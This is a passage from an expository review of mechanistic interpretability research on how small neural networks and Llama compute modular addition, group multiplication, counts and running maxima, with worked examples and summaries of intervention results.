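The multiplication networks of Satariyan and colleagues represented the carry on a ring. Small networks that learn modular addition, which gives the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$, rely almost entirely on codes of this kind. The textbook procedure adds the numbers and subtracts $p$ if the total is $p$ or more. Its intermediate variables are the total and a bit that records whether to subtract. Trained networks also compute exact variables, but different ones, so a researcher who logged only the textbook's variables would find no match.

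### Adding angles

The trigonometric method turns numbers into angles. It uses a whole number $k$, called the frequency, and sets $w = 2\pi k/p$. The method has three steps.

1. Encode $a$ as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle, and $b$ likewise. The number $p$ would land on the same point as 0, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.
2. Combine the two points with the addition formulas:

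$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

3. Give every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others, as long as $k$ and $p$ have no common factor. The third step is easy for a network, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants that it can store as weights. The second step requires products of activations, which a weighted sum can't compute.

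For 7 + 8 modulo 10 with $k = 1$, each unit corresponds to 36 degrees. The 7 becomes 252 degrees, or the point (−0.31, −0.95), and the 8 becomes 288 degrees, or (0.31, −0.95). The formulas give (−1, 0), which is at 180 degrees, the angle for the correct answer, 5. Adding the angles directly also gives 180 degrees, since 252 + 288 = 540 and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 180.

With one frequency, the neighbouring answers score almost as well as the right one. A second frequency separates them:

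| Candidate answer $c$ | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead over the runner-up grows from 0.19 to 1.50, which is a good reason for a network to use several frequencies at once.

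### Why correlation misses these neurons

A neuron whose activation is exactly $\cos w(a+b)$ has exactly zero correlation with the ordinary sum $a+b$ over all pairs of inputs. For any fixed $a$, the angle $w(a+b)$ takes equally spaced positions around the circle as $b$ runs from 0 to $p-1$, so the neuron's average activation is 0. The activation is therefore uncorrelated with $a$ and, by the same argument, with $b$, so it is also uncorrelated with their sum.

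The remainder itself is hardly a better target. For $p = 113$ and $k = 14$, a neuron whose activation is a wave of any phase has a correlation of less than 0.06 with $(a+b) \bmod 113$, even though the remainder fully determines the activation.

Regression finds the neuron immediately if the researcher supplies the right columns, but the hard part is thinking to use angles. Regressing the neuron's trace on $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ gives an $R^2$ of 1 at the right frequency and 0 at every other. For $p = 113$ there are only 56 frequencies to try, because $k$ and $113-k$ give the same waves apart from a sign, and a Fourier transform tests them all at once.

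### The network for modulus 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They noticed that its weights and activations were periodic and worked out the algorithm from that pattern, rather than starting with a known one. The network has 512 hidden neurons in its feedforward layer. It first memorised its training examples and began to answer new sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through them, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

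The table that turns each number into a vector used six of the 56 possible frequencies, and only five mattered later in the network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the hidden neurons to the answers depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted wave in $a+b$ explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations.

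Individual neurons match the algorithm's variables less cleanly than the directions do. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ at a single frequency, and their products. The fit explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). The neurons therefore form separate groups by frequency (44 neurons belong to frequency 14), but the variable $\cos w(a+b)$ is a weighted sum over the neurons in a group.

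They then changed the network to see whether it relies on these waves. Its original loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted waves | Rises 3% |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons that follow $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ | Falls 77% |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | Falls 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions | Falls 50% |
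| Remove the ten directions | Rises to 5.27 |

The improvements are percentages of a loss that was already close to zero, so they are less impressive than they look. The last row is stronger evidence, because removing the ten directions raised the loss above 4.73, the loss from guessing at random. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

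The waves appeared well before the network could use them on new sums. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much of the network's performance depended on the five frequencies, and found that the mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on new sums stayed flat. Performance on new sums improved suddenly afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. Lepori and colleagues found the same order for $a^2$.

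### Clocks and pizzas

These tests establish which waves the network computes, but not how it multiplies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that there are two ways to do it. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. In the "clock" method, attention helps to multiply the coordinates and so adds the angles, as in the formulas above. The "pizza" method only averages the two points:

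$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the answer. For 7 + 8 modulo 10 the midpoint is (0, −0.95), at 270 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 540 degrees, or 180, which again means 5. For 2 + 3 it is (0, 0.95), on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling 90 degrees also gives 180.

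The feedforward layer does the doubling. Zhong and colleagues checked its outputs without explaining how it produces them, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) filled the gap by treating the layer as a numerical integral. Suppose many ReLU neurons each respond to a different direction $\varphi$, and the next weights multiply their outputs by $\cos 2\varphi$. If the midpoint has length $r$ and angle $x$, the sum over neurons approximates

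$$\int_0^{2\pi} \text{ReLU}\big(r\cos(x-\varphi)\big)\cos 2\varphi \, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\, r\cos 2x.$$

A second set of weights, $\sin 2\varphi$, gives the sine. No single neuron doubles an angle, so even a researcher who knew the algorithm would fail to find one that does.

The pizza method, unlike the clock method, has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle from which to read the answer. Modulo 10, for example, 0 + 5 and 1 + 6 both have their midpoint there, but their answers are 5 and 7. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still give a weak signal. The predicted score is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cos w(a+b-c)$, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, this formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores,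 against 75% for the clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, since a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. The network with ordinary attention still got every sum right with three circles. It also scored 0.85 on a measure of how little the score depends on the distance between the inputs, compared with 0.17 for the fixed-attention network.

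Two papers from 2025 question whether these are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you replace a sum modulo 10 with a sum modulo 2 and a sum modulo 5. For 7 + 8, these sums are 1 and 0, and 5 is the only number from 0 to 9 with those remainders.

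A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, but a frequency still narrows down the answer. In the table for 7 + 8, the numbers 4, 5 and 6 score highest on the circle for $k = 1$, and 2, 5 and 8 score highest on the circle for $k = 3$. Only 5 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbours an approximate coset, and prove that if frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to $\log p$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about this rate. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that split it exactly.

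The researchers can't explain one exception. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained table of number vectors learn all of the roughly $p/2$ frequencies. Adding either a table or a second layer reduces the number to a handful.

This account is broad enough to cover almost any network that combines a few waves, so it doesn't by itself refute the distinction between clocks and pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. Before the feedforward layer, 7 + 8 and 2 + 3 should map to the same point in a clock but to opposite points in a pizza. Over all inputs, a clock's points form a circle and a pizza's fill a disc.

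They grouped the neurons by frequency and applied PCA to each group's values before the ReLU. In the first layer, nearly every neuron receives

$$\cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R),$$

where $\varphi_L$ and $\varphi_R$ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, as they nearly always were in both kinds of transformer, all neurons in the group depend on just two numbers, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. Those are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two. Two components explained over 99% of the variance, even in the trained "clock" that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of further networks and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

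That seems right for the first layer of these networks. But their outputs still differ, since they depended much more on the distance between the inputs in one network than in the other. The findings of five frequencies and ten directions for modulus 113 also still hold, because a pizza's feedforward layer produces the same waves in $a+b$. But the account of the preceding step changes. The 2023 tests removed waves after the two numbers had been combined, so they couldn't distinguish between two ways of combining them.

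### When the waves are in another order

A researcher who expects waves can still miss them by listing the numbers in the wrong order. In earlier analyses, networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of Fourier transform.

Every number from 1 to 10 is a power of 2 modulo 11. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into the addition of angles. For example, $2^7 = 128 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$ and $2^3 = 8$, so we can multiply 7 by 8 by adding the exponents 7 and 3 modulo 10. The sum is 0, and $2^0 = 1$, which is also the remainder when 56 is divided by 11. When the numbers are sorted by their logarithms, the network's code uses few frequencies and its neurons fall into clean groups, but the same neurons seem to mix every frequency when the numbers are sorted by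 size.

### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group called $S_5$, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Three teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden ReLU layer, to combine two shuffles, and each reached a different conclusion about its neurons.

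Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, read them as parts of matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, or $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations:

$$\rho(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos wa & -\sin wa \\ \sin wa & \cos wa \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying two of these matrices reproduces the addition formulas. To find the answer, one computes the character (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for $abc^{-1}$ for each candidate $c$. The character is largest when $c^{-1}$ cancels $ab$. For rotations it equals $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, twice the earlier score, so the trigonometric method is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do this for every group, using irreducible representations, which can't be broken into smaller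 blocks.

Their main network for $S_5$ supported the idea well. The characters of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. Using only that part of the scores lowered the test loss by 70%, while removing the remainder left the loss unchanged. They also reported extracting the product matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the activations.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number that records whether a shuffle is even or odd. Instead, it found that a neuron's input from each shuffle takes only a few distinct values. All shuffles that leave card 5 in place form a subgroup, meaning that combining any two of them gives another. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed shuffle gives a coset, such as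 all the shuffles that move card 5 to place 1. For each neuron, there was some subgroup such that the neuron's input was nearly constant within each of its cosets.

For example, one type of neuron checks whether the combined shuffle moves card 5 to place 1. If the first shuffle moves card 5 to place $j$, and the second moves the card in place $i$ to place 1, then the combined shuffle moves card 5 to place 1 exactly when $i = j$.

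| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first shuffle, by $j$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second shuffle, by $i$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs cancel only if $i = j$. If the neuron is active, the combined shuffle doesn't move card 5 to place 1, and the output weights lower the score of every answer that would. ReLU also sets the neuron's output to zero when the total is negative, so a second neuron with opposite signs has to cover those cases. There are 25 pairs of card and place, and knowing whether the shuffle moves each card to each place is enough to identify it.

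Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's inputs reduced accuracy to 0%, because the inputs no longer cancel, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes each neuron respond to any total except 0, lowered the loss. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well, since the number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the characters.

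Both sides had now backed their account with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains why both seemed to work. In one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$, there are five evenly spaced vectors, one per card, and the matrix of a shuffle moves these vectors among themselves just as the shuffle moves the cards. Wu's team call such a set a $\rho$-set. A neuron has the form

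$$\text{ReLU}\big(b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two shuffles, $b$ and $b'$ are vectors from the set, and $a$ is a fixed direction. Each term is a weighted sum of the entries of a matrix, as the first account requires. But a shuffle can only turn one of the five vectors into another, so each term takes at most five values and is constant on cosets, as in the second account. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the card example are what one gets by measuring the five vectors along one direction. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has both properties exactly when it comes from a $\rho$-set.

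Their account also specifies how the neurons work together, which earlier accounts had left open. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, so a set of five vectors requires 25 neurons and a set of ten requires 100. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled to see networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The account explains this, because the representation learned more often has the smaller set of vectors and so needs fewer neurons.

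To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a computer-generated proof of the network's accuracy. The program takes the weights and an explanation, and does the following:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out by how much the ideal network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
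4. It counts the inputs for which the preference is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of those right.

A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy, so a proof is evidence of understanding only if it takes less time than that. For 100 trained networks, testing every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and the $\rho$-set proof took 0.75. The $\rho$-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, while the proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for all 100.

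These proofs favour the unified account, but they settle the question for only about half of the networks. Many of the others lack some of the pairs of vectors or use a direction $a$ that varies from neuron to neuron. Wu and colleagues also caution that a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may make overly pessimistic choices.

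Their check on Stander and colleagues' interventions is more damaging. They repeated the interventions on a network where the coset account couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the account, though the interventions could have refuted it.

### Llama's number circles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate around a circle of twelve, even though large language models have circular codes for months and weekdays. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic do not compute the total before reducing it, but in Llama the total is an intermediate variable, although Llama stores it as a set of waves.

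They used DAS to search for the month, the offset and the answer at the last word of the question. Just before layer 18's feedforward sublayer, swaps of the month and of the offset succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, success for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work almost perfectly. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums followed a similar pattern. The circle of months couldn't be reliably detected at this position until layers 22 to 25.

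Swaps between tasks can show whether the site holds 14 or February, whereas either value would produce the right month in a swap between two month questions. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Copying from the August question into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers. The swap also recovered correct totals from questions that Llama gets wrong. For example, copying from the question about twenty months after October could produce 30, which suggests that Llama's mistake came later, in converting the total to a month.

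The network represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's own account of the work, goes through 6 + 8 circle by circle. The sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. These three circles can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the larger ones have to supply the tens digit. The smaller circles seem to make the result more precise, because 14 and 15 are very close together on the circle with period 100.

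A circle of period 10 gives the last digit of 8 + 5 without any carry. This may be partly why Mueller and colleagues had so little success finding a carry in the same model.

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output weights point into the subspace that DAS had found for the answer. Only 28 met their threshold, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 divide into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle of the same period. Removing the two neurons of period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Each of the 28 neurons multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of them receive one of the numbers being added through one sum and the other number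 through the other sum. That would be a convenient way to compute the products in the addition formulas.

The evidence for the circles is weaker than the evidence for the total. Probes trained on ordinary sums could steer Llama's answers about months, a strong result for a task they were not trained on. But the steering worked only when the circles were enlarged to ten times their natural size, which pushed the activations far outside their usual range. Goodfire concedes that this leaves the explanation incomplete.

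### A bag of heuristics

The well-known earlier paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these findings. It studied four language models, including Llama3-8B, and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Each neuron recognises a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons detect other patterns, such as an input within a certain range or two odd inputs. The right answer gets the highest score because it receives the most of these small increases.

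Replacing the outputs of attention heads and feedforward layers with those from other questions showed that a few heads bring the numbers to the last position, where the feedforward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Replacing everything outside this circuit with its average preserved 96% of the model's performance on the study's measure. Tests of individual neurons then showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

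For the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, an automatic procedure compared the questions that activate each neuron most with the questions that fit a given pattern. It counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match, and classified 91% of the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also removed the neurons for one heuristic at a time and compared the effect on questions that fit its pattern with the effect on questions that don't. They conclude that the heuristics together explain most of the models' accuracy.

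Some of the disagreement is about what to call the same neurons. A researcher might call a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 4 a heuristic when looking at it alone, but part of a circle when looking at it with the other neurons of period 10. The interventions also support different claims. Nikankin and colleagues' interventions show that a small set of neurons is sufficient for arithmetic, and the patterns describe when each neuron is active, but these results don't rule out that the neurons jointly compute a sum. The swaps between tasks show that Llama has a common variable for the sum, which we wouldn't expect from a set of unrelated rules, and removing the 28 neurons shows that it depends on them.

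However, the newer work covers only addition, with numbers up to 100, in a single model. The earlier work covers all four operations and results up to 1,000, and nearly half of the important neurons for each operation are specific to that operation. Even for addition, the 28 neurons may not be the full set. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the rest of the layer, the small loss of accuracy came mostly from sums of two large numbers. The circles are now the better explanation for small sums in Llama, but nobody has shown that the heuristics for division, or for 226 − 68, can be reduced to anything simpler.

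## Counters and running maxima in recurrent networks

The networks for modular addition take in both numbers at once, but a recurrent network reads one item at a time. If it must read a sequence of symbols and then write the same number of symbols, it has to keep a count in its hidden state, just as a recurrent adder has to keep the carry.

The network also applies the same weights at every step, so a researcher who finds the count at one step can look for it in the same place at the next. Each neuron has an activation at every step of every input, so 1,000 sequences of ten items give 10,000 values to match. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) calls recurrent networks an ideal proving ground for mechanistic interpretability because their design forces them to learn step-by-step algorithms. Researchers have turned some small recurrent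 networks into ordinary code.

In 2016, researchers used regression to find units in a translation network that tracked the length of the output. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav plotted the activations of LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps, and found cells that count symbols. Neither method can show that a network uses its count.

### A count and a phase

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested this by intervention in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler gated design, on sequences that begin with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token. The network then has to produce one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end marker. The networks learned only to predict the next token, and the training data contained no explicit count. Training omitted the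 quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, but five networks of each kind reached over 99% accuracy in tests that included them.

At least two programs could do this:

- The up-down program keeps a count, which rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response token, and a phase, which records whether the trigger has appeared. It stops when the count returns to 0.
- The up-up program counts demonstration tokens and response tokens separately, and stops when the two counts are equal.

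The programs give the same outputs but respond differently to swaps. Suppose the base has had three demonstration tokens and one response, and the source has had five and two. Without a swap, the base should write two more responses. If the source's up-down count replaces its own, it should write three. With the source's demonstration count it should write four, and with the source's response count only one.

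Grant and colleagues used DAS to look for each variable. A swap succeeded only if the network wrote exactly the right number of remaining responses and then stopped. In one version of the task, the response token differed from the three kinds of demonstration token. In another, a single token served for both, so only the state could tell the network which phase it was in. The table gives the IIA for networks with 128 hidden neurons:

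| Variable | GRU, different tokens | LSTM, different tokens | GRU, same token | LSTM, same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 95% | 99% | 37% | 96% |
| Phase | 94% | 99% | 37% | 95% |
| Demonstration count | 48% | 54% | 25% | 86% |
| Response count | 42% | 54% | 40% | 80% |

With different tokens, both kinds of network clearly fit the up-down program better. The scores for the phase are a little less impressive than those for the count, because the base and the source are in the same phase in about half the tests, and a swap that did nothing would pass those. The 37% for the GRUs with a single token is therefore lower than a swap with no effect would score.

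PCA hints at what those GRUs do instead. In the GRU that Grant and colleagues plotted, the state moves along a line during the demonstration. At the trigger, it jumps to the start of a parallel line and moves along it in the same direction, at a speed that depends on the number. They wrote a third program that works this way, covering a fixed distance in steps whose size depends on the number, but its IIA was only 58%.

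They then allowed DAS to use any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, which lets it separate variables that are read and changed along different directions. For example, suppose one neuron has the activation $c + p$ and another has $p$, where $c$ is the count and $p$ the phase. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives the count, but changing only the count requires changing only the first neuron. A rotation can't separate these two variables because it has to read and change the activations along the same directions.

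With such maps, the count and the phase reached 99% in the GRUs with a single token, but the two separate counts reached 97 and 98%, so the test no longer distinguished the programs. In the LSTMs with different tokens, the demonstration count rose from 54 to 98%. Swapping that count between two inputs in the response phase can work only if the states contain more than the difference between the two counts, which is all the up-down program needs. The map, like a probe, can use such leftover information even if the network doesn't.

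The flexible maps don't fit every program, since the third reached only 89% in the GRU with a single token. Grant and colleagues conclude that a linear map can recover the count and phase from these GRUs and control their behaviour, but not that the GRUs have two distinct variables. That seems fair, and the rotation remains the better test of which program a network runs.

### Two neurons that look like counters

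Many neurons contribute to both variables. In a smaller LSTM with 20 neurons, Grant and colleagues noticed two neurons whose activations closely followed the count. Swapping both neurons' activations gave the predicted behaviour in only 40% of cases, and the mistakes had no regular pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping a single direction found by a linear map worked in 83% of cases, so choosing neurons by correlation alone would have missed most of the counter.

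Even the best subspace behaves only approximately like an integer variable in a program. In a GRU with 128 neurons, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. This may be partly because large counts are rarer in the training data, since every sequence that reaches 20 passes through the smaller counts first. The data used to find the subspace had the same imbalance, so some of the failures may come from an inaccurate subspace rather than from the network.

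Wider networks gave higher scores, perhaps because two variables are more likely to lie at right angles in more dimensions. During training, the IIA rose at about the same time as the accuracy, so the GRUs don't seem to have first learned a separate answer for each number and later combined those answers into a counter.

### Transformers count again at every step

A transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to carry a count. In two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector after the first layer at a response token with one from another sequence. In a recurrent network, this would replace the network's entire memory of the sequence. The transformers still continued the original sequence in 96% of cases. DAS also failed to find a running count in them, with an IIA of about 13%.

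The program that fits better assigns 1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token, and recomputes the sum at every step. If attention weights the tokens equally, it computes the average of these values. After three demonstration tokens and one response token, the average is $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. After three response tokens it is 0, which is the signal to stop. A neuron that held this average would not track either the count or the number of tokens, since six demonstration tokens and two response tokens also give 0.5.

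Swapping the tokens' values reached an IIA of 80%. These transformers could also distinguish positions, which gave them a second signal for when to stop. Grant and colleagues then added filler tokens so that position no longer revealed the count. They report in the text that the IIA rose to 93.5%, but a table in the appendix lists that figure under a different version of the task. In a one-layer transformer without position information, adding the contribution of extra tokens in the attention calculation moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

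They also prove that a transformer needs at least one attention layer per step if it has to compute each new count from the previous one, so two layers can't update a count 20 times in this way. A researcher who knew only the up-down program would not find it in the transformers, even though they do the task as well as the LSTMs.

### Finding the second-largest number

In these experiments, the researchers had the candidate programs before they searched. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, published small networks whose algorithms are mostly still unknown. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The family that ARC has studied longest reads $n$ numbers and gives the position of the second-largest. The networks have no biases:

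$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W h_t + u\,x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = V h_n.$$

The position with the highest score is the answer. In the smallest network there are only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of its weights led to a hand-built version that always gets the answer right. Its two neurons start with

$$p = \text{ReLU}(x_0), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}(-x_0),$$

so that $p - q$ is always $x_0$. After the second number they hold $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The score of the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or $x_1 - x_0$, and the score of the second position is the opposite. For 3 and 5 the scores are 2 and −2, which correctly selects the 3.

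The network that ARC has studied but not fully understood reads ten numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0. It has 16 neurons and 432 parameters: 16 input weights, 256 weights between neurons and 160 output weights. It gets 95.3% of sequences right.

### A running maximum in the weights

ARC started from the weights instead of matching traces. Rescaling the neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged, made many weights close to 1, −1 or 0. Neurons 2 and 4 then turned out to depend almost only on each other and the input. If $n_2$ and $n_4$ are their activations and $x$ is the next number, the rounded weights give

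$$n_2' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \text{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4).$$

Let $m$ be the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. Suppose that $n_2 + n_4 = m$ before $x$ arrives. Afterwards, neuron 2 holds $m$, which is now the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds $x - m$ if $x$ is larger than $m$ and 0 otherwise. Their sum is the larger of $m$ and $x$, which is the new maximum. Both neurons start at 0, so their sum equals the running maximum at every step.

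Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair:

$$n_6' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - x), \qquad n_7' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x).$$

Neuron 7 holds the distance from the latest number up to the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the number just before the latest one, because $n_2$ is a step behind. Neuron 1 combines all four:

$$n_1' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x).$$

It leaves out the number two places before the latest one. Here are the five neurons on the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5:

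| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

After the third input, neuron 2 holds the maximum, 1.2, and neuron 4 is 0 because 0.5 is not a new maximum. Neuron 7 holds $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$. Neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2, so its maximum is 0.5 and it holds $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Neuron 1 leaves out the 0.3, which doesn't change the maximum, so it also holds 0.7. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest.

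A search for matching traces would have found some of this. A programmer would probably log the largest number, the second-largest and their positions. Neuron 2's final value would equal the logged maximum in about 90% of sequences, because the last of ten random numbers is the largest one time in ten. The researcher would have to shift the log by one step to see that the match is closer than that. A maximum that leaves out one number wouldn't be in the log, because an ordinary program doesn't need it.

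Reading the weights also has an advantage over sampling because the formulas it gives hold for every possible input, apart from the error introduced by rounding the weights.

### The other eleven neurons

ARC extended the same idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten maxima that leave out one number, with 99% accuracy. But this network uses 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built version. Most of the 11 remaining neurons have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small groups that one can study alone.

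Another problem is that ARC's formulas round the network's weights to 1, −1 or 0, and the resulting errors grow as one neuron's formula builds on another's. Such errors can be controlled in a network written for the purpose. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes recurrent ReLU networks written to imitate given state machines, which are programs that move between a fixed set of states. All 25 passed their tests, and in most cases the solver had bounded the rounding error for every input without running the network. But those networks' weights followed a known design, while ARC's came from training.

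Readers made further progress in the comments on the forum version of *AlgZoo* (2026). One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and looked at what each receives from the previous state, before the next number arrives. This is roughly

$$a(\delta)\,M + b(\delta)\max(S, 0),$$

where $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ is the second-largest, and $\delta$ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets. ARC's formula for neuron 6 is a special case. It receives $S$ (or 0, if $S$ is negative) when the latest number is the largest, and $M$ otherwise, so $a$ and $b$ switch between 0 and 1. The fit therefore agrees with the weights, and it adds neuron 8, which ARC hadn't explained.

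Another reader, Keane, set all but the two largest input numbers to zero, which raised accuracy to 100%. With these inputs, the state moves along a spiral after the numbers arrive, and the output weights turn its angle into a position. Swapping the order of the two numbers changes the state by a smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, which shifts the answer from one of their positions to the other.

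Keane also found that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable once a large number has arrived. Knowing which neurons are active at each step removes the ReLUs from the calculation and reduces the remaining steps to a single matrix, but the matrix is different for each of the 90 pairs of positions. Removing almost any part of the network sharply lowered its accuracy, so none of the 11 neurons can be ignored.

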